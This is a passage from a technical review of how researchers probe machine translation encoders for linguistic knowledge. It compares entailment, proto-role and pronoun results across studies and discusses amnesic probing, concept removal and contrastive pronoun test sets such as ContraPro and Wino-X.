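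On DPR, codelength could distinguish two kinds of failure that both score 50%. A probe that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a codelength of 1 bit per label. A probe that has memorised the training pairs, and gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 on new ones, is wrong half the time and has an average codelength of 1.7 bits per label.

Description length does not correct for shortcuts, and in a sense it favours them. A clue such as an ungrammatical hypothesis is easy to learn from a few examples, so it compresses the labels well. The useful figure is the reduction in code length when the probe is given both sentences instead of the hypothesis alone. An untrained encoder provides a second comparison.

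### Predicting the vector instead of the label

All these checks start from the vector and try to predict the label. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the vector from a set of linguistic features. They measure the share of the vector's variance that the regression fails to explain,

$$UV = 1 - R^2,$$

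then remove one set of features, fit the regression again and see how much this share rises. The increase shows what those features contribute beyond the others.

Predicting features from a vector and reconstructing the vector from those features can give very different results. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds better than the baseline, even though the sounds made up a negligible part of the vector. Removing the features for speech sounds barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all the variance unexplained.

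In BERT, removing syntactic features worsened the reconstruction even when the regression still had word vectors, so the words alone did not account for the syntax in BERT's representations. Removing the word vectors worsened the reconstruction more.

This design could test whether the encoders capture proto-roles or only the syntax that goes with them, a doubt Poliak and colleagues raised about SPR. The regression would predict the context vector from the averaged word vectors, the grammatical structure and the SPR ratings of the subject and the object. If removing the ratings did not make the predictions less accurate, words and syntax would explain why the encoder appears to capture proto-roles, at least as far as a linear regression can detect. For FN+, the regression could predict $u - v$, the change in the vector when one word replaces another, from the two words, any change in part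 of speech and the raters' score.

The SPR version doesn't use the hypothesis templates or the entailment classifier, so they can't inflate the result. But the result depends on which features the researcher includes, and a rating may seem important only because the feature set describes the syntax badly. A feature that accounts for little of the variance may still matter to the translation model, since a slight difference between two vectors may be enough to change the decoder's choice of word.

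## What other translation encoders and classifiers show

The 2018 scores come from four LSTM encoders and two ways of turning their states into a sentence vector. Other researchers have changed both, and some frozen translation encoders have passed 70% on general entailment tests with three labels, compared with at most 48.9% in 2018. Translation encoders therefore do not always score low on entailment. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the encoder, because most studies also changed the classifier, and nearly all used SNLI or MNLI instead of recast pairs.

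### Forcing the sentence through one vector

Unlike the 2018 translators, the English-to-Czech models of Cífka and Bojar have to pass everything the decoder needs through a sentence vector. The researchers trained them on 57 million sentence pairs and varied how the encoder makes the vector. Some models use the end states or a pooled vector. Others use a design called compound attention, which keeps part of the flexibility of ordinary attention. If each row of $H$ is the hidden state at one word, the encoder computes

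$$M = AH,$$

where each row of $A$ is a set of attention weights over the words. Each row of $M$ is then a weighted average of the states, and the part of the encoder that produces it is called a head. The rows of $M$ together form the sentence vector, and the decoder attends to them instead of to the words.

The encoders then stayed frozen while SentEval, a toolkit from Conneau and colleagues, trained small classifiers on the vectors. These are the results for SNLI and SICK, in percent, with two comparison models at the bottom:

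| Sentence vector | Heads | BLEU | SNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End states, given to the decoder at every step | – | 15.5 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
| Compound attention | 1 | 14.8 | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| End states, given once | – | 10.8 | 69.2 | 81.1 |
| Max pooling, given once | – | 5.4 | 68.5 | 81.7 |
| Mean pooling, given once | – | 10.6 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| Joined heads, given at every step | 4 | 16.1 | 66.0 | 79.5 |
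| Compound attention, larger vector | 4 | 17.9 | 65.2 | 78.0 |
| Compound attention | 4 | 17.1 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| Compound attention | 8 | 18.4 | 63.2 | 76.6 |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | – | – | 66.0 | 78.2 |
| InferSent | – | – | 83.7 | 86.4 |

Models that translated better tended to produce worse sentence vectors. Across Cífka and Bojar's measures of representation quality, the average correlation with BLEU was −0.57 for the Czech models. The correlation calculated from the nine translation models in the table is −0.59 on SNLI and −0.67 on SICK.

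The number of heads explains much of this pattern. Models with more heads had higher BLEU scores (a correlation of 0.87) and lower representation scores (−0.81 on average). Among the five models with one head or none, BLEU has a correlation of about 0.67 with SNLI accuracy and close to zero with SICK accuracy. Five models are too few to show that better translation improves the vectors, but these results don't suggest that it harms them.

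Part of the drop from adding heads may come from the classifier. In the Czech models, the heads divided sentences into stretches of roughly equal length. Cífka and Bojar had hoped that each head would pick out a meaningful unit, such as the subject or the object. When a passive sentence swaps the positions of subject and object, different heads pick them up, so the same participant is encoded in a different part of the vector. Interaction features would then fail to match the two encodings, even if both vectors recorded the participant correctly.

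The Czech scores look much better than those from 2018, but much less impressive beside stronger baselines. The best SNLI score, 70.2%, is only about one point above the 69.0% that Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues got from hypotheses alone, although they trained their whole model on the labels. On SICK, Wieting and Kiela's randomly projected word vectors scored 82.7%, slightly more than the best Czech encoder, though their sentence vectors were about four times as long.

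Cífka and Bojar also tested paraphrase directly, using photos with five captions each. For each caption, they found the caption with the nearest vector among 25,000 and checked whether it described the same photo. The best Czech model in the table succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for averaged GloVe vectors and 26.2% for InferSent. These results fit the low FN+ scores better than the entailment results do, though two captions of one photo are often not strict paraphrases.

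### LASER

Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, got a stronger result from LASER, an encoder for 93 languages. LASER is a five-layer bidirectional LSTM. Max pooling turns its states into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which is the decoder's only connection to the source sentence. The training data contained 223 million sentence pairs, with English and Spanish as the target languages.

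For entailment, Artetxe and Schwenk froze the encoder and trained a classifier with two hidden layers on MNLI. The classifier received both sentence vectors, their product, and their absolute difference. It scored 73.9% in English on XNLI, which has 5,000 test pairs in the same format as MNLI.

They compared this score with two baselines from *XNLI* (2018): averaged pretrained word vectors, which scored 64.5%, and a bidirectional LSTM trained on MNLI itself, which scored 73.7%. So a frozen encoder trained only to translate did as well as an encoder trained for the task. LASER also scored 18 points more than the hypothesis-only model did on MNLI, so its classifier almost certainly used the context.

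When Artetxe and Schwenk added entailment to LASER's translation training, English accuracy rose from 73.7% to at most 75.2%. This small gain suggests that training on translation alone had left out little of what this kind of network needs for MNLI.

LASER is strong evidence against treating the 2018 scores as a limit on translation encoders. The richer classifier of Poliak and colleagues also used max pooling, interaction features and a hidden layer, yet it scored only 40.1% to 44.9% on matched MNLI. Artetxe and Schwenk's other experiments rule out two explanations for the gap:

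- *Depth.* A version of LASER with one layer still scored 70.9%, while the 2018 encoders had four.
- *Number of languages.* A version trained on 18 languages scored 73.0%, less than a point below the full model.

Two large differences remain. LASER had about a hundred times as much training data as the 2018 encoders trained on UN text, and during training its decoder received information about the source sentence only through the pooled vector. In the 2018 models, the researchers applied max pooling only after training. No experiment separates the effects of these two differences, and the classifiers may also have differed in how well they were trained.

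A high MNLI score also does not show which kinds of inference the vectors support, because a classifier can get many examples right from word overlap alone. Artetxe and Schwenk did not test proto-roles, paraphrase or pronouns separately.

### Attention with about as much data as in 2018

In *Training Multilingual Machine Translation by Alternately Freezing Language-Specific Encoders-Decoders*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020) trained encoders that are a closer match to the 2018 ones. They used 2 million sentences from the European Parliament in English, German, French and Spanish, and gave each language its own encoder and decoder. These were Transformers, which use attention in place of recurrence. The decoder could attend to every word, so the encoder did not have to compress the sentence into one vector.

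The researchers trained the translator in two ways. For each version, they froze the English encoder, averaged its states, and used the interaction features to train a classifier with 128 hidden units on MNLI. The classifiers scored 58.1% and 60.2% on the English XNLI test. For the higher-scoring version, the researchers had alternately frozen encoders and decoders during translation training, so that each part had to work with others that could not adapt to it.

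These scores are about 10 points above the best MNLI scores from 2018, but only 3 to 5 points above the hypothesis-only score of about 55% on MNLI. Averaging instead of max pooling may explain some of the improvement over the richer 2018 classifier, as may the Transformer, the parliamentary text and the extra languages.

The alternating schedule improved both entailment and translation, the latter in all twelve directions between the four languages. This comparison covers only two models, but it counts against a general conflict between translating well and representing sentence meaning well.

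### Letting the classifier compare words

In *Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Classification Using Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Eriguchi, Johnson and colleagues (2018) reported a much higher score with a frozen encoder, 84.41% on SNLI. Their encoder had four LSTM layers and was trained on 36 million English-French sentence pairs, used in both directions. The same network scored 76.70% when trained on SNLI from random weights. Fine-tuning the pretrained encoder on SNLI barely changed the score, which was 84.42%.

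However, their classifier received the states at all the words and used co-attention to relate each word in one sentence to the words in the other. It could therefore connect "possesses" in a context directly with "has" in a hypothesis. It pooled each sentence only after this step, then computed the difference and product of the results. The 2018 classifier had to find such a replacement using only two vectors, each summarising a whole sentence.

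Eriguchi and colleagues also tried a simple linear classifier on mean-pooled states, and they tested both classifiers with only the lower parts of the encoder. All the classifiers learned from English pairs, but the researchers also tested them on French translations:

| Frozen parts used | Simple, English | With co-attention, English | Simple, French | With co-attention, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
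| Word vectors only | 65.18 | 82.43 | 49.66 | 56.66 |
| Up to layer 1 | 67.99 | 83.40 | 58.19 | 64.74 |
| Up to layer 2 | 67.00 | 83.63 | 61.01 | 72.81 |
| Up to layer 3 | 67.26 | 84.17 | 60.55 | 74.33 |
| Up to layer 4 | 67.26 | 84.41 | 61.61 | 74.11 |

In English, the more complex classifier added about 17 points, whether it received the full encoder's states or just the word vectors. The four LSTM layers added only about 2 points with either classifier. Most of the advantage over random starting weights also came from the word vectors, since they reached 82.43% on their own. The full encoder's 84.41% is therefore mainly evidence of what a classifier can learn from half a million labelled pairs when it can compare words.

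The upper layers raised the French score by about 17 points with co-attention and 12 with the simple classifier. A classifier trained on English can only handle French if the encoder represents the two languages similarly, and the upper layers evidently make those representations more similar. Translation training taught the encoder this similarity, but the higher scores don't necessarily reflect knowledge of entailment. If the vectors for the French word for "sleeping" resemble those for the English word, a classifier that learned to treat "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction in English can do the same in French.

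The amount of translation data mattered too. Halving the data lowered English accuracy with co-attention from 84.13% to 80.79%. That is lower than the word vectors alone scored after training on all the data, so part of the loss may come from poorer word vectors. The 2018 UN-text encoders were trained on only 2 million sentence pairs.

The simple classifier scored 67.26% with mean pooling and only 61.19% with max pooling. Its encoder came from a model with attention, as the 2018 encoders did, which suggests that max pooling may have lowered the MNLI scores of Poliak and colleagues' richer classifier. LASER's success with max pooling is consistent with this, because its encoder learned to translate through the pooled vector.

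### A random encoder with the same classifier

In their random baseline, Eriguchi and colleagues trained the encoder along with the classifier, so the baseline doesn't show how well the classifier would do with a frozen encoder that had never learned to translate. In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) made that comparison on MNLI. They trained LSTM encoders with the same architecture on different tasks, including English-to-German translation, then froze them. Their entailment classifier also used attention across the two sentences and received ELMo's character-based word representations through a direct connection.

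On MNLI's development set, the classifier scored 72.0% with the translation encoder and 73.8% with a random one. Even an encoder trained on MNLI reached only 75.6%. The classifier and the word representations accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, so a high score from such a classifier is very weak evidence about the encoder.

Kim and colleagues' main interest was in function words, such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions. They wrote nine tests in two formats. Four ask whether a single sentence, or a division of text into two sentences, is acceptable. One of the bad examples is "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh", where "but" expresses a contrast that isn't there. The other five tests use entailment. "Today there are more than 300,000", for instance, entails "Today there are not less than 300,000". The table gives accuracy in percent:

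| Test | Format | Random encoder | Translation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words | Acceptability | 51 | 55 | 67 |
| Articles | Acceptability | 59 | 61 | 72 |
| Conjunctions | Acceptability | 53 | 59 | 63 |
| Sentence boundaries | Acceptability | 51 | 68 | 71 |
| Prepositions | Entailment | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Negation | Entailment | 55 | 55 | 53 |
| Spatial expressions | Entailment | 54 | 55 | 54 |
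| Quantities | Entailment | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| Comparatives | Entailment | 48 | 56 | 55 |
| All nine | | 54 | 58 | 62 |

Translation training helped on every acceptability test, and by 17 points on sentence boundaries. On four of the five entailment tests, it changed the score by no more than one point. The exception, comparatives, has only 89 pairs, and five other random encoders averaged 51% on it, so the 8-point lead could easily be chance.

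The two formats used very different classifiers. For acceptability, a small network received a pooled vector and learned from about 400 examples. For entailment, the classifier with attention learned from all of MNLI and had no further training on the function-word pairs. As in Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiments, what the encoder had learned mattered more when the classifier had few labels. Translation may therefore teach an encoder something about prepositions or negation that the entailment test could not detect.

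### Proto-roles and pronouns without sentence vectors

None of these studies used the recast pairs. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) reused some of the annotations behind those pairs to probe for information about proto-roles and pronouns, without pairing sentences with hypotheses. Adam Poliak and Benjamin Van Durme also worked on this study.

One of the encoders was CoVe, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM trained to translate 7 million English sentences into German. CoVe's vector for each word joins the encoder's top-layer state with the word's GloVe vector. In "The antibody killed the virus", the probe would receive only the vectors for "antibody" and "killed", and predict which proto-role properties the antibody has. For pronouns, it would receive the vectors for the pronoun and one candidate antecedent, and predict whether they refer to the same thing.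 The probe, which has a hidden layer, does not receive the other words' vectors, so any information it has about those words must come through the encoder.

This design avoids several problems of the 2018 test. No template can give away the answer, and the classifier does not have to match a participant across two sentences. It also doesn't depend on two end states to preserve a word from the middle of a sentence. Words can still give away the label, so Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the GloVe vectors alone. The scores are F1, which combines how many predicted labels are correct with how many correct labels the probe finds:

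| Task | GloVe alone | CoVe | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core semantic roles, such as agent and patient | 56.2 | 81.0 | 92.6 |
| Coreference in ordinary text | 72.9 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text (SPR1) | 73.7 | 77.1 | 84.8 |
| Proto-roles, web text (SPR2) | 76.6 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| DPR | 52.1 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

SPR1 contains the annotations that White and colleagues recast as SPR. CoVe scored 3.4 points higher on SPR1 than the word vectors did, which is more than the margin of error of about one point. So a translation encoder adds a little information about proto-roles beyond what the participant and the verb provide, but the word vectors alone already reach 73.7.

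The core-role results help show whether the 2018 encoders captured proto-roles or just syntax. CoVe gained almost 25 points on core roles, which are closely tied to grammatical structure. Its states clearly encode who did what, yet this helped little with awareness or volition. One reason is that the nouns and verbs already predict many proto-role labels. A better encoder can still predict more of them, since ELMo scored 7.7 points higher than CoVe. ELMo's word-level layer, which ignores context, reached 80.1 and also beat the full CoVe encoder. For proto-roles, good representations of single words seem to help more than the context that translation training adds.

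Accuracy on DPR stayed close to chance. CoVe beat GloVe by 2.2 points, within a margin of error of about 3, and ELMo did no better than its own word vectors. BERT-large, a much deeper language model, averaged 61.4, but some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. Encoders trained in other ways also failed, even when the probe received the pronoun and the candidate directly, so pooling a whole sentence into one vector cannot be the only reason for the 2018 result on pronouns. DPR has so few examples that it may not show what an encoder knows about pronouns.

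### NLLB and SONAR

NLLB, a more recent Transformer, translates between about 200 languages. Schmidt, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation for Model Stacking Unlocks Cross-Lingual NLU in 200+ Languages*, report that translation encoders do worse on language-understanding tasks than XLM-R, a smaller multilingual encoder trained on plain text. They attribute the weakness to missing world knowledge and common sense, which models acquire from language modelling on huge text collections. DPR depends heavily on such knowledge.

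Schmidt and colleagues then fed the frozen NLLB encoder's word states into Llama 3, a large language model, training a projection and small adapters to connect the two. On entailment and other tasks, the combined model outperformed Llama given NLLB's English translations of the test sentences. The encoder's states thus preserve much information that a large language model can use. But Llama received the context and hypothesis together, with a vector for each token, so the result does not show that the NLLB encoder had already computed proto-roles or identified paraphrases.

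SONAR is closer to the 2018 test because it gives each sentence a single vector. Its successor, described in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), produces vectors of 1,024 numbers and covers more than 1,500 languages. On a set of sentence-pair tasks, such as recognising duplicates, the new model did better than other multilingual encoders trained only on translations, but worse than the best general-purpose embedding models. The scores come from the cosine similarity between the two sentences' vectors, with no trained classifier.

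Cosine similarity is a poor test of entailment because it stays the same when the two sentences are swapped. *Omnilingual SONAR* also notes that this similarity reflects only what the models learned from translation data. The new model's encoder started from the weights of a Llama language model, so even its better scores may come partly from language modelling.

A retrieval test in the same paper bears more directly on FN+. The encoder must pick the English translation of a foreign sentence from candidates that include deliberately similar wrong sentences. Across 80 languages, the error rate was 9.9% for SONAR and 3.0% for its successor. A single vector can evidently preserve small differences between sentences when training rewards it, as the successor's training did by including wrong answers that were hard to tell from the right one. An FN+ classifier would still have to decide whether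 a difference changes the meaning.

Researchers already use SONAR vectors as a standard for sentence meaning. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) trained linear maps from frozen speech encoders to SONAR's text vectors, then checked whether each spoken sentence's mapped vector was closest to the vector of the correct English text. This measures whether a speech encoder preserves enough information to identify a sentence's translation, which it could do without making it easy to tell which participants in the sentence acted on purpose.

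As of December 2026, there seem to be no published results for frozen NLLB or SONAR encoders on recast SPR, FN+ or DPR. The experiment would need few resources, since both encoders are available and only the classifier needs training. Until someone runs it, better retrieval and higher scores on general tasks are weak evidence that modern translation encoders would do well on the recast sets.

### Separating the causes

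Several studies varied the encoder, pooling, classifier or dataset while keeping most of the others fixed, but none varied all four together. On general entailment, the classifier made the largest difference, and pooling mattered more than the encoder's upper layers. The low MNLI scores from 2018 could therefore be due in large part to how Poliak and colleagues extracted and compared the vectors.

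The recast datasets should be judged separately. For proto-roles, the span-based probe provides evidence that translation training contributes a little. For pronouns, changing the probe did not produce a clear success. None of these studies retested FN+, so its low scores could still come from the encoder, the pooling, the classifier or the faulty pairs.

The table lists the cleanest comparisons. The scores are accuracy in percent, except for Tenney and colleagues' F1.

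| Factor | Change | Test | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | From word vectors to all four layers, simple classifier | SNLI | 65.18 → 67.26 | Eriguchi and colleagues |
| Encoder | From word vectors to all four layers, co-attention | SNLI | 82.43 → 84.41 | Eriguchi and colleagues |
| Encoder | From half to all of the translation data | SNLI | 80.79 → 84.13 | Eriguchi and colleagues |
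| Encoder | From one to five layers | XNLI, English | 70.94 → 73.67 | Artetxe and Schwenk |
| Encoder | From random to translation-trained | MNLI | 73.8 → 72.0 | Kim and colleagues |
| Pooling | From max to mean, simple classifier | SNLI | 61.19 → 67.26 | Eriguchi and colleagues |
| Pooling | From max to mean, translator retrained | SNLI | 68.5 → 67.8 | Cífka and Bojar |
| Classifier | From simple to co-attention, full encoder | SNLI | 67.26 → 84.41 | Eriguchi and colleagues |
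| Dataset | Gain from GloVe to CoVe, same probe design | Core roles | 56.2 → 81.0 | Tenney and colleagues |
| Dataset | Gain from GloVe to CoVe, same probe design | SPR1 | 73.7 → 77.1 | Tenney and colleagues |
| Dataset | Gain from GloVe to CoVe, same probe design | DPR | 52.1 → 54.3 | Tenney and colleagues |

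## Whether the translator uses what the classifier finds

A good probe score shows that a classifier can read some property from an encoder's vectors, but not that the decoder relies on that property when it translates. The decoder can also rely on a property that the classifier fails to read.

The Spanish translation of "The parent fed the child because she was hungry" should use *la niña* for the child. Suppose one number in the encoder's end states is $1$ when "she" refers to the child and $-1$ when it refers to the parent. A linear probe could then resolve the pronoun every time. But if the decoder gives that number no weight and always produces *el niño* because the masculine form is more common in its training data, the translation is wrong even though the information is in the encoder's states.

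Suppose the number is only in the encoder's state at "child". The decoder attends to that state when it produces the Spanish noun and correctly chooses *la niña*. A probe that receives only the end states scores 50%, although the translator depends on the information.

### Information that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy probed encoders for properties that were useless for the encoders' training task. They trained LSTM encoders to classify MNLI pairs in which both sentences have a main verb in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it couldn't help predict the label. They did the same with pairs whose subjects were all singular and pairs whose objects were all singular. For comparison, they trained other encoders on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI pairs.

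The probe then had to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural, in new sentences. Guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies for encoders that used the LSTM's last state:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varied | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
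| Tense | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| Number of the subject | 81.5 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Number of the object | 72.7 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 62.0 |

Holding the property constant lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points. The probe's training data excluded the words that carried the property in the test sentences, so memorising words can't explain the scores. The starting word vectors mattered far more than the task did. An SPR score that depends on which nouns refer to people could also come from the starting word vectors, whether or not the decoder uses that information.

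Researchers found the same thing in a synthetic test. An encoder had to help decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. With smaller encoders, the probe did worse but accuracy on the task stayed the same. Encoders with spare capacity seem to keep details they don't need. The 2018 encoders may have had spare capacity too, since their sentence vectors had 1,000 numbers each.

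### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test of use: delete the property from the model's hidden states and see whether the model gets worse at its own task. For a property with two values, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weights $w$ give a direction that separates the two values.
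2. Project that direction out of every state $h$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a classifier scores within one point of the majority baseline.
4. Pass the cleaned states to the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, to see how much damage any removal does.
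6. Add the correct value of the property back as an extra input, retrain the layers that follow, and check whether performance recovers.

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, step 2 gives $h' = (0.5, -0.5)$. Then $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the classifier gets no information from $h'$.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose own task is to predict words. Before they removed anything, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

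| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

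A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so BERT did make some use of this information. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

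Elazar and colleagues reason that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. This reasoning doesn't hold for the 2018 probe, because it was linear and received only the end states.

### Damage to correlated information

Step 1 is the weak point. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier can put weight on a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the correlated feature helps separate the hardest examples by a wider margin.

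Suppose one number in a state is $1$ if a participant acted on purpose and $-1$ if not, and a second number is $1$ for grammatical subjects and $-1$ for everything else. People who act on purpose are usually subjects, so the classifier might learn the weights $(2, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Projecting out that direction changes two subjects as follows:

- A subject who acted on purpose goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.2, 0.4)$.
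- A subject who did not goes from $(-1, 1)$ to $(-0.6, 1.2)$.

After the removal, the second number is no longer the same for both subjects. A decoder that had relied only on that number, perhaps to choose a verb ending, would therefore behave differently, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the decoder had been using volition.

Kumar and colleagues produced this error with MNLI. They ensured through training that their contradiction classifiers didn't use negation words such as "nobody", so removing negation should have had no effect. Instead, repeated removal reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. Comparing with random directions wouldn't expose the error, because random directions mostly miss the useful information. Step 6 might expose it, because information about whether a sentence contains "nobody" can't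 replace everything else the classifier had lost.

Repeated removal also takes out most of the representation. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions for grammatical relations from BERT's states, which have only 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment and compares the original method with two that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average state of that class and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives word prediction accuracy after each removal, with the effect of removing equally many random directions in brackets. The original accuracy was 94.1%.

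| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, random directions did more damage than the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so those results can't show that BERT uses those two. The gentler methods give a clear result for all three and reduce the apparent importance of grammatical relations from 85 points to between 7 and 15. But they don't fully resolve Kumar and colleagues' objection, because the difference between two averages includes every feature that tends to accompany the property.

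### Removing volition from a translation encoder

The 2018 test stops at the vectors, but its data could support a removal experiment. The entailment label itself can't be the property to remove, since it belongs to a pair of sentences and the decoder translates only one. Volition would work:

1. Take the encoder's top-layer state at the main noun of each SPR participant, and divide the states according to whether the participant chose to be involved.
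2. Subtract one group's average from the other's to get a direction.
3. Remove that direction from the states at all the source words, and from the final state that starts the decoder. Removing it only from the sentence vector would leave the decoder free to attend to the untouched states.
4. Check the removal with a separate probe trained on the original states. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) takes a removal to be complete when such a probe gives every value of the property the same probability.
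5. Compare the probabilities of a correct translation and one with the wrong marking of volition, before and after. Repeat with random directions and with sentences whose translation doesn't depend on volition.

The target language has to mark volition, as Hindi and Japanese do. BLEU would be a poor measure because a wrong marker may change only one word in a sentence.

To limit the damage to correlated information, the averages should come from participants who are alike in other ways. In Reisinger and colleagues' examples, the assassin and the untrained woman are both human, both grammatical subjects, and both killed someone, but only the assassin chose to. A direction based on many such pairs would contain less information about whether a participant is a subject or a person than one based on all of SPR. However, SPR may not have enough such pairs, and any linear method could miss information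 that the decoder uses nonlinearly.

### Contrastive pronoun tests

Researchers can get simpler evidence from translations. A translation model can assign a probability to any target sentence, so they can give it two translations that differ in one pronoun and check which one gets the higher probability.

Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues wrote 200 such pairs for English to French in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (2017). In one, a person who hates flies spots another, and the reply is "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you". The translation of "it" should be *la* if the previous French sentence has the feminine *mouches*, and *le* if it has the masculine *moucherons* (gnats). The set balances the two genders, so a model that translates the reply without the previous sentence scores exactly 50%.

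This work only weakly supports the DPR result of Poliak and colleagues, who cited it as a sign that translation models are poorly suited to resolving pronouns. The ordinary model scores 50% by design, because the noun the pronoun refers to is always in a sentence that the model doesn't receive. Models that also encoded the previous English sentence did no better, but the best model, which produced the previous French sentence along with the current one, reached 72.5%. The test also requires tracking a French noun's gender, whereas DPR requires working out which event makes sense.

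A larger test set called ContraPro allows a closer comparison. Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) extracted its 12,000 examples from film subtitles for *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*. The German for "it" is *er*, *sie* or *es* in 4,000 examples each, so guessing would score 33%. A recurrent model that translated one sentence at a time scored 44%, but it got 85% of the *es* examples right and only 17% of the *er* examples, so it mostly defaulted to the most common pronoun. The best model that used context scored 60%.

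In 2,400 of the examples, the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun, as it is in DPR. On these, the recurrent model scored 57%, an ordinary Transformer 70% and the best Transformer 75%. So translators do resolve many pronouns within a sentence. Most subtitles aren't written to be tricky, however, and a preference for the subject or the nearest noun may often be enough to get the pronoun right.

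Müller and colleagues point out that a high score means only that the system finds the correct translation more probable than the altered ones. It might produce a different sentence altogether when it translates freely.

### Wino-X

Emelin and Sennrich (2021), in *Wino-X*, removed the easy cues. Their test uses twin sentences like those in DPR:

- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large.
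- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In German, the trophy is feminine and the suitcase masculine, so "it" should be *sie* in the first sentence and *er* in the second. For each English sentence $X$, the model scores two translations $Y$ that differ in the pronoun, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)\right)$$

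A lower perplexity means a more probable translation. The examples come from WinoGrande, a large English collection of such twins, and number between about 2,200 and 3,800 for each target language. Bilingual raters judged 100 examples per language. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Translator | Parameters | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | 66–73 million | 50.3 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
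| Transformer, big | 313–364 million | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| mBART50 | 611 million | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Bilingual raters | – | 84 | 88 | 87 |

All nine translators performed at chance. As with DPR, a model that gives the same answer for both twins gets exactly one right.

Emelin and Sennrich tested which source words affected the choice of pronoun by replacing a word's vector with zeros and measuring how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Removing the word that determines the correct pronoun, such as "large" or "small", had little more effect than removing other words. The translators' pronoun choices reflected how often each gender occurred in the training data.

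Fine-tuning the big models on balanced examples reduced that preference by more than 70% for German and Russian but raised accuracy by at most 3.2 points in any language, so the preference was not the main obstacle. Adding a penalty for making the wrong pronoun more probable helped more, raising accuracy to 56% for German and 59% for French, though Russian stayed at 53%.

These results make the DPR scores easier to interpret. The probe could have failed on DPR because it was linear, had too few examples or received only the end states. But the decoders in Wino-X also failed, even though they had access to all the source words' states and were trained on at least 14 million sentence pairs. Their encoders may still contain some trace of the right answer, but the translators made almost no use of it. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests used Transformers and the pronoun "it", while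 the 2018 encoders were LSTMs and DPR's pronouns often refer to people.

### Newer translators and large language models

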